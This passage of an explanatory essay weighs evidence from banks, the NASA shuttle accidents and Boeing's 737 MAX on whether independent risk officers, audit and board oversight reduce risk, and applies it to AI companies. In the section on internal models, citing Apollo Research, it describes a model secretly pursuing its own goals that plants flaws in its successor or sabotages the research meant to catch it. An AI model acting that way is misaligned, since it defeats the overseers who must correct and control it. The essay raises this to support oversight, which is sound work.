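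The reporting line did seem to matter. The researchers had details of it for 85 mostly larger banks, which lost 26% of their share value on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, and compared with banks where no risk officer reported to either the board or the chief executive, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues think this is because a chief executive trying to make the bank grow may pay less attention to risk than the risk officer wants, and an officer who reports to the chief executive has no other route to the directors.

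These differences are very large, but they depend on very few banks. The risk officer reported to the board in only seven of the 85 banks, and to the chief executive in only six. A single bank that beat expectations by 70 points would raise the average of a group of seven by 10 points.

Access to the board also doesn't help much if the officer loses the job for using it. Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until it dismissed him in 2004. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2009, he wrote that he had told the board to slow down and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him. The new head of risk came from sales. HBOS replied that KPMG, its auditor, had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. By then the bank had nearly collapsed and needed a rescue by its rival Lloyds TSB and the government. Moore had complained largely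 about sales pressure in the branches, but loans to companies caused most of the damage, so the bank might have failed even if it had kept him.

### When risk officers went with more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, came to a much less comfortable conclusion. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, after regulators introduced rules to restrain risk-taking, and their holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower defaults.)

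The three sociologists studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to a University of Toronto account. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, including swaps and credit derivatives. They weren't more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

Part of the explanation is that risk managers had come to see their job as increasing profits for a given amount of risk. They had lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about catastrophe, and responded by presenting themselves as people who could do this. Complex derivatives looked like a good way to do it. The other part is that once a bank had a senior executive for risk, its other managers may have felt less need to watch their own behaviour, an effect that psychologists call moral licensing.

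A head of preparedness at an AI company who needs allies may start to define the job as helping launches go ahead, and researchers may worry less about a model because they assume someone else is checking it. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banking, found that the officers disagreed about their role. Some wanted to be an influential expert voice in major decisions, while others wanted to build risk formally into how the bank measured performance.

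Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so holding more of them doesn't necessarily mean losing more money. After controlling for bank size, Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a bank's index before the crisis and the amount of derivatives it traded during the crisis. The Toronto account doesn't contradict that finding, because it concerns whether a bank had a risk officer at all, not how strong the officer was.

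### Did the officers cause the difference?

A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also make safer loans. Its lower losses would then come from its caution, and a reckless bank would not reduce its own losses by giving its risk officer the same power.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks of similar size, and didn't strengthen it any faster. The crisis apparently didn't change their attitude to risk.

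The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer, which would make good officers look useless. Over the whole period Ellul and Yerramilli studied, the simple correlation between the index and very large losses is close to zero, but the link is much clearer after they adjust for features such as size and funding. In the crisis years, the link appears even without adjustment. Comparing AI companies without adjusting for how dangerous their models are would be just as misleading.

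Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of any permanent culture of caution. But a bank could still have become more cautious one year and both promoted its risk officer and cut its risks. The researchers therefore predicted the later strength of each bank's risk management from changes at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. A bank tends to follow its peers, but its peers' decisions shouldn't depend on its own appetite for risk. The link between risk management and very large losses remained, although the statistical support was weaker. Banks of similar size also tend to do similar business and face similar rules, so the method probably doesn't remove every other explanation.

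Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no valid way of doing this. They measured governance before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused the reporting lines, and their result held after they controlled for each bank's performance in 1998. But boards that asked for a direct line to the risk officer may also have been more careful in other ways.

The derivatives study's contrast between risky and safe contracts is a useful check, because banks with risk officers should have bought more of both if they had simply been growing faster. However, a bank that had already decided to expand into complex derivatives might have hired a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli did find stronger risk management at banks with larger derivatives trading businesses.

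### A law that forced banks to appoint one

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, came closer to an experiment. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to study what happened when banks had to comply.

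One study compared banks that a law required to create a chief risk officer role and a risk committee with banks that already had them. It also compared banks just above the law's size limits with banks just below. Risk fell after the law passed, but neither the officer nor the committee seems to have been the reason. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk.

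The banks did write more about risk. The word "risk" appeared 170 times in the average annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the new posts as a nuisance, or filled them with people who weren't qualified to catch serious problems.

This is the best evidence on causation, but the researchers recorded only whether a bank had a risk officer, not how much power that person had. Their comparison around the $50 billion limit also used only banks with $20 billion to $80 billion in assets. Only 15 of the 72 banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample were that size in 2007, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

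| Study | Banks | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72, 1995–2010 | Strength of the risk officer and board committee | Stronger risk management went with smaller extreme losses |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372, with reporting lines for 85, 2007–08 | Whom the risk officer reported to | Higher returns if the board, lower if the chief executive |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had a risk officer | More use of risky derivatives |
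| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94, 2005–15 | Whether the law made the bank appoint one | No reduction in risk |

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies measured different things. Those that looked only at whether a bank had a risk officer found no benefit or found harm. The favourable results come from studies of how strong risk management was, or of who heard the officer's warnings. Balasubramanyan and colleagues likewise take their own result as a sign that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the post.

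### What carries over to AI companies

Some experts want AI companies to appoint chief risk officers as well. Judging by the evidence from banks, the appointment alone would probably achieve little, and reporting directly to the board would matter more than an impressive title. OpenAI's arrangements look weak by this standard, because it advertised the head of preparedness as a job within a department, and its head of safety reports to an executive who also runs research.

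But banks' risk officers have help that AI safety officers mostly lack. Government supervisors examine large banks continuously and can order them to fix problems, so a risk officer who is losing an argument can point out what the supervisor will say. This help is not always enough. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although the law required a bank of its size to have one. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. In its review, the Federal Reserve criticised the bank's directors and managers, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The vacancy, which was shorter than OpenAI's ten months without a head of preparedness, probably wasn't the main cause, because the bank had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017, when it had a risk officer.

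Banks also have capital rules, which require shareholders to fund a minimum share of the bank's assets. These rules give the risk officer a limit to defend that the chief executive can't change. A capability threshold serves a similar purpose at an AI company, but the company sets the threshold itself and can change it.

Borrowers default every day, so a bank's risk officer can support a warning with records of thousands of similar loans, whereas a head of preparedness has to argue about a catastrophe that has never happened. Past losses can mislead, though. One explanation for the financial crisis is that bank managers judged risk from history and ignored events that had seemed very unlikely.

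Most of these studies also measure success by what happened to the bank and its shareholders, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Evidence that risk officers are good for shareholders therefore doesn't show that they would protect the public. In the earlier worked example, a risk officer who protected the company perfectly would still approve a release with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

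No one will soon be able to repeat the bank studies on AI companies, because there are too few companies. The result on reporting lines came from only thirteen banks, and SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks covered twelve AI companies.

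## Accident inquiries at NASA and Boeing

The bank studies compare many companies but reveal little about what happened when a risk officer objected. Accident inquiries cover one organisation at a time, but in far more detail, because investigators can question witnesses and read internal documents. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that such a view into an organisation is "normally not possible".

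### Challenger and the overnight reversal

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets recommended against launching Challenger the next morning, but it reversed its recommendation later that night. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Engineers at the company, Morton Thiokol, worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of a booster. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first of the two seals in a joint. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

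The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. In a conference call, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disputed his reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

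If Hardy meant it, Thiokol had something close to a veto that night. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised they weren't persuading the managers. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager in the room then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. When Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

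The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol had the power to stop the launch but had a strong commercial reason not to use it. A safety officer at an AI company who holds a veto and many shares is in a similar position.

Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This was nearly impossible. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he didn't have the data. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had not failed, so a proof that they all would fail would have been wrong.

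Mulloy had a reasonable argument too. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the cold didn't obviously explain the problem, and Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful ones. But the coldest tests he cited were at 30°F and didn't use a real booster joint. Nobody had shown that the joint was safe at the temperature forecast for the morning, which under NASA's usual standard should have been enough to delay the launch.

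The officials who could have cancelled the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy thought it was a matter for his own level of management and that Thiokol had settled it. He had also waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of seal damage, for six flights in a row without the officials above him knowing. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. The same failure could happen under OpenAI's framework, because the company's leadership can overrule its safety advisers without telling the board.

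No one thought to invite a NASA safety representative to the call, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with surprise. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across NASA, but only two of his 20 staff worked on shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of the department that developed the hardware. These offices had also missed that trouble with the O-rings in these joints was becoming more common, rising from one of the first nine shuttle flights to more than half of the next 16.

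### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The commission recommended a safety office with enough staff, direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office and had its head report directly to the administrator, the agency's top official. Formally, this was the kind of reporting line associated with better results at banks.

NASA's safety reforms after the 1986 Challenger accident did not prevent a second disaster. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the crew was in danger without pictures that might have provided the evidence. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and all seven astronauts died.

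The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had again required engineers to prove that a situation was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the safety staff who attended the meetings about the foam strike were largely silent.

The board attributed the safety staff's silence partly to money. The head of the new safety office had never received direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff still got most of their funds from the programmes they were checking. The shuttle programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from each NASA centre. One manager had four overlapping roles and had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff could approve the engineers'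 work or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

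The authority's main power would be to refuse waivers, which are permissions to fly with a part that doesn't meet the usual standard. Only the authority could grant them, so a manager in Mulloy's position would have to fix a faulty seal or convince someone who gained nothing from launching on time. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. NASA had come to rely heavily on waivers. It listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had issued waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

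Applied to OpenAI, the Columbia board's proposal would take away the chief executive's power to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The board based its proposal on organisations that had managed similar dangers well. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, whereas none of OpenAI's heads of preparedness has stayed in the job for a year. In the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, managers can't relax a requirement without approval from two separate bodies. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, has to certify in writing that each one is ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches Aerospace checked and 14.6% for commercial launches.

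These comparisons probably overstate the effect of independence. The launch figures come from a briefing at a forum connected with the Aerospace Corporation, and military and commercial launches may differ in other ways. The Navy also trains its staff intensively on past accidents, and its leaders ask for dissenting opinions.

### How NASA's new authority worked in practice

NASA placed the technical authority in its chief engineer's office. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which NASA set up to check its response to the board, thought the plan matched what the board intended. But some people at NASA still opposed the new authority, and the group said it would take time to see whether the authority could overcome their opposition. NASA also rejected the board's advice that the safety offices at its centres should report to headquarters, and the group sympathised with NASA's decision.

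Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, reported that seven of the group's 26 members were much more critical. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, described how staff avoided the waiver system. Reviewers had criticised the shuttle programme for having too many waivers, so the fuel tank team proposed listing gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", arguing that the tank would then need no waivers. An authority that controls waivers can't refuse one that nobody requests, and OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had the same weakness.

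Crippen and colleagues also heard a senior manager say at a design review that items didn't have to be certified to fly. Nobody at the table objected, not even people more senior than the manager.

In July 2005, the first shuttle flight after the accident again shed dangerous pieces of foam. NASA grounded the fleet, according to Rob Coppinger of Flight International.

The next flight tested the reforms more directly. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would leave too little time for the remaining flights before the fleet retired. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal his decision, because they agreed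 that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery returned safely.

Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, could still launch over the objections of his two most senior safety advisers. But they had more influence than Thiokol's engineers, because Griffin heard their objections himself, had to answer them and took public responsibility for the risk.

### Boeing employees who approve designs for the regulator

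A government regulator has to approve each new aircraft design, but the manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules. Boeing still pays these employees and decides on their promotions.

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led a House investigation, wrote that Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, claiming it would operate only far outside normal flight. MCAS activated during normal flight on both aircraft.

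The House committee found several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information. According to an extract in AirInsight, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't report them to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address them.

A Boeing survey from November 2016 suggests why representatives might stay quiet. DeFazio and Larsen reported that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The 29% measures fear of retaliation, not how often retaliation occurred. The 39% may be too low, since people who are afraid to report pressure may also hesitate to mention it in a company survey.

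The FAA later sent Boeing two letters about possible undue pressure on these employees, according to Claims Journal (2020), but the first was dated June 2019, after both crashes. Being paid by the FAA instead of Boeing didn't always help either. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). An outside regulator is therefore a weaker check than it seems if its managers defer to the company.

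The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) credits the report to staff of the Democratic majority, which could make its findings look partisan. The survey figures are harder to dismiss on those grounds because they came from Boeing.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee Boeing chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and supervisors may not interfere with these employees' work. The law also required a panel of experts to review the arrangement.

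The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised how these employees were managed, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to furlough first. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety.

Pressure on the authorised representatives appears to have continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing around the time of the panel's review. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards. The proposed fines equalled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The same month, the FAA let Boeing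 resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the regulator had taken over.

### What the three cases have in common

In each case, the people checking for danger depended on the organisation or project they were checking, as safety officers at AI companies do. An AI company could copy the Columbia board's solution by having its directors set the safety team's budget, so that an executive who wanted a launch couldn't reduce it. That might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team get its computing power.

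Schedules also mattered in all three cases. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have asked Thiokol whether it wanted him to wait until April. Columbia's managers were under pressure to keep construction of the International Space Station on schedule. Four months before the first 737 MAX crash, a supervisor on the plane's assembly line warned senior Boeing managers about schedule pressure. A fixed date was enough to make each warning look like an obstacle, without anyone having to order an unsafe launch or delivery.

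The burden of proof mattered most in the two shuttle accidents, and it may matter even more in AI, where tests often give unclear results, as Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge did. Unclear results will delay a release if the product team has to prove that the model is safe, but not if an officer has to prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI required proof of safety when it restricted Astra before it was sure of the model's rating.

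The evidence of fear of retaliation is clearest at Boeing. At NASA, engineers worried about Columbia simulated landings with blown tyres "after hours", which the board took as a sign that they were reluctant to use official channels. The Challenger testimony contains less evidence of fear. Boisjoly felt "badly defeated", but he said that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves.

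### Why inquiries can mislead

Investigators start with a disaster, so they seldom examine a weak safety office that was lucky enough to avoid one. NASA's safety staff were already weak during many of the 24 successful flights before Challenger, and another 87 flights returned safely between that accident and Columbia. Two losses in 113 flights is a terrible record for a vehicle that carries people, but a manager who dismissed a warning before any one flight would probably still have seen the shuttle return safely. For the same reason, Discovery's safe return in 2006 is poor evidence that Griffin was right to overrule his advisers.

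Accident inquiries also leave out cases where a strong safety office prevented an accident. If Thiokol had stood by its advice against launching Challenger in the cold and NASA had waited for warmer weather, there would have been no commission, and some managers would probably have remembered the delay as a costly overreaction. To measure how much independence helps, researchers would need to count both accepted and rejected warnings and find out how many were justified.

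Later books and articles about the Challenger accident don't necessarily provide independent confirmation of the commission's account. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that accounts of the accident have relied largely on the commission's evidence and interpretation. Witnesses also testified knowing how the flight had ended, which gave them reason to remember their doubts as stronger, or their pressure on others as milder, than they had been.

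## What experts propose and what surveys of experts and staff find

Companies in many industries divide responsibility for risk among three groups, so that nobody is the only judge of their own work. Risk managers call this the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it.

The teams that research, build and sell AI models are the first line of defense. They are responsible for the risk, so the research lead has to find out whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon and, if so, reduce the danger. The second line is a separate risk function under a chief risk officer, which gives the research teams expert help but also challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Unlike them, it isn't part of the company's management.

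Suppose the research team reports that a new model's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests. The risk staff ask which requests the team tried, add some cleverer ones and find that the safeguards block 85%. The auditors would find out whether the risk staff had enough time and access, and which figure the chief executive saw before the launch. They wouldn't normally repeat the test.

The model doesn't give the risk function a veto. The chief risk officer can challenge the research teams, but only the board can overrule or replace the chief executive.

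### Where a head of preparedness fits

OpenAI advertised a job that spans two of the groups in Schuett's scheme. The job includes overseeing the design of safeguards, which Schuett assigns to the research teams, and building the tests that inform launch decisions, which is closer to the work of the risk function.

Suppose that, a week before launch, a filter built by the head of preparedness's team still lets through some requests for help with a weapon. To report this, she has to admit that her team hasn't finished its job. Even if she is honest, she may test the filter only against attacks she thought of while designing it. But the people who built a filter know its weak points best, so a company that separates building from testing has to make sure the builders share what they know with the testers.

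Responsibilities for research and safety also overlap among senior executives. OpenAI's head of safety reports to an executive who also oversees research. Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer, and in Schuett's scheme an executive such as a chief scientist is ultimately responsible for the research teams' risks. Schuett thinks AI companies should arguably avoid giving the risk function's duties to technical safety teams, which rarely see risk management as their job.

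In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three lines model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say risk staff can become too close to the people chasing profits, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors would make boards better informed, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how reliable that estimate is.

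Auditors would be especially useful when a safety framework requires the company to stop unless its safeguards are good enough. Stopping costs so much that everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company had really checked or had treated the check as a formality.

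Internal auditors could also hear complaints. In one of Schuett's examples, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the case straight to the board. With an internal auditor, OpenAI's directors would have depended less on luck to learn of the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India.

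Schuett concedes that auditors could slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. If the flaws were serious, the board might have ordered new tests, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could also have been in the company's interest.

Internal auditors can also lose their independence, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors as well. The benefits of internal audit depend on who does it, and few people know both auditing and AI. Most big technology companies already have internal auditors, but Schuett wrote in his earlier paper that they often neglect AI's risks to society.

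He also acknowledged a complaint from other industries that auditors intervene too late. An audit that finds a flaw after a model launches is too late to stop that release, though it can improve the next decision.

### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a model heavily without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, generating data and agentic work, and that it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An officer who could only veto releases would have had no say over that use.

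In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate team and an oversight board for such models. One of their main worries is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might help build its successor. It could plant flaws in the new model or sabotage the research meant to catch it, so a check just before release might come too late.

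Under their proposal, qualified experts would test a model for this kind of deception before staff could use it. The oversight board would then decide who could use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access, for example, and sales staff little or none. The team would keep the board informed of the model's abilities and any new uses staff found for it. The board could review usage every day, and software could automatically lock out anyone who broke the rules.

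This board would make the final decisions on internal use, so it would have more formal authority than OpenAI gives its head of preparedness or its Safety Advisory Group. Its members could come from outside the company or from a government agency, but they would still depend on the team for most of their information.

The company would have to slow some of its most valuable research and show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. Stix and colleagues suggest governments could offer something in return, such as help with security, energy supplies or faster permits. They call their plan a first prototype. Apollo also tests models for deception, so it could gain work if companies adopted the plan.

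### Protecting the officer

The safety officer needs some protection from the people who want to launch, whoever makes the final decision. In Schuett's scheme, the chief risk officer reports both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Reporting directly to the board prevents the chief executive from softening or omitting a warning before the directors hear it. Evidence from banks supports this, though it covers very few of them. The drawback is that executives may tell the officer less if they expect the directors to hear about it.

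A rule that only the board can dismiss the officer would stop a chief executive from firing someone for objecting. It would need to cover reassignment too, since all three of OpenAI's heads of preparedness moved to other jobs inside the company. The rule would also make it harder to replace an officer who was bad at the job.

Pay can influence an officer even if nobody threatens her. If she holds $2 million in company shares and a launch raises the share price by 5%, she gains $100,000. Fixed pay, with no shares or launch bonuses, would remove this reason to approve a model. But the company might then struggle to attract good candidates, who could earn shares as researchers instead. The rule would also exclude founders, the officers a chief executive finds hardest to remove, unless they sold their shares.

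A separate budget, set by the board, would prevent executives from denying the safety team the staff or computing power it needs. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have direct funding for the same reason. An AI company's budget should specify the amount of computing power, perhaps as a share of each quarter's total, because OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team was too vague to enforce. The company would have to pay for some capacity that its product teams could otherwise use, even when no launch was near.

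The least burdensome protection is a rule that a chief executive who rejects the officer's advice must give written reasons, with a copy to the board. This would prevent the chief executive from overruling the officer quietly. OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board. The main drawback is legal risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a concern from a workshop that companies' information about known risks could become evidence in lawsuits against them. Staff who share that concern may prefer to give their advice by phone rather than in writing.

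These protections make the directors, who can stop a launch, more likely to hear an honest objection, but they don't give the officer the power to stop one. The objection can help only if the written reasons reach the directors before the launch.

### What experts said in 2023

Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts on how AI companies should manage risk. They invited 92 people in April and May 2023, and 51 responded, including 25 who worked at AI companies. They asked how much respondents agreed that companies should adopt each of 50 practices. Twenty of the questions were optional, so fewer people answered them.

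| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 of 51 (92%) | 2 | 0 |
| Internal audit team, independent of senior management | 44 of 51 (86%) | 3 | 0 |
| Risk committee on the board | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 | 4 |
| Chief risk officer | 30 of 38 (79%) | 1 | 4 |
| Treat internal use of a model much like a release | 28 of 36 (78%) | 3 | 1 |

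On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice in the survey, so a chief risk officer was slightly less popular than most of the other ideas. Respondents disagreed in fewer than 5% of all ratings. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements made it easier to agree.

The survey's wording also limits what it shows about a veto. It described a chief risk officer as a senior executive responsible for risk management and didn't mention any power over releases, so respondents could agree whether they wanted the officer to have a veto or only to advise. On a question more relevant to a veto, 32 of 38 respondents agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models. But the question's examples were technical steps such as changing the training data, so respondents may not have been thinking about a safety officer's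 consent to a launch.

Company employees supported pausing somewhat less than the other respondents did. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers mainly invited people with a record in AI safety and governance, so the sample doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

The survey was also done before Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks later in 2023. As far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, the leading AI companies did not yet have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, so respondents could not judge how well these worked there.

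### What staff think

Evidence about staff opinion is more recent but much less systematic. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

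OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Apollo's proposal is based on the same reasoning. According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, a veto over releases would matter much less.

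Mills had more than two dozen unnamed sources, which is a lot for a news story, but she didn't survey a representative sample of staff, and the article doesn't give the number who disagreed. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. At a company with 5,000 employees, two dozen people could be nearly all of the worried staff or a tiny fraction of them. Her sources are better evidence that a serious debate is taking place than of how many people are on each side.

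Other reports have similar limits. In August a single source told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In a Fortune (2026) article about an Anthropic researcher's resignation, one person said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Unless he meant senior researchers, this is hard to reconcile with the complaint by some of Mills's sources that executives are out of touch with the dangers. He also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, a safety officer could convince senior colleagues that a model is dangerous and still lose the argument about releasing it.

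Staff had similar worries before the incidents of 2026. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report that the US State Department had commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI. For the report, Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees said privately that they worried about how managers' incentives affected decisions. Many feared they would lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke out in public.

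An AI company could get better evidence by surveying its safety staff anonymously, as Boeing did with the employees who approved its designs. It could ask how many had felt pressure to approve a model, and how many believed that an objection from the head of preparedness would stop a launch. If the board received the answers each year, directors wouldn't have to wait for someone to resign to see whether the pressure was getting worse.

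## What the law requires and whom it protects

A head of preparedness who loses an argument with the chief executive has little legal recourse. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks and protects safety staff who report serious dangers. It doesn't give anyone inside a company the power to stop a release, and neither do the comparable rules in New York and the European Union. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the strongest legal power to stop a release, under agreements the company made with two state attorneys general in 2025.

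| Instrument | Demands on internal decisions | What a safety officer gets | Enforcement | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Protection for reporting dangers | California attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same | No new protection | New York attorney general and financial regulator; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
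| EU Code of Practice | Assign responsibility for risk and fund the work | A claim to resources | European Commission, under the AI Act; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary; fines under the Act possible since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agreements | Let the SSC oversee safety and halt releases | Nothing directly | Attorneys general, through the courts | In force |

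### Fines for breaking a company's own rules

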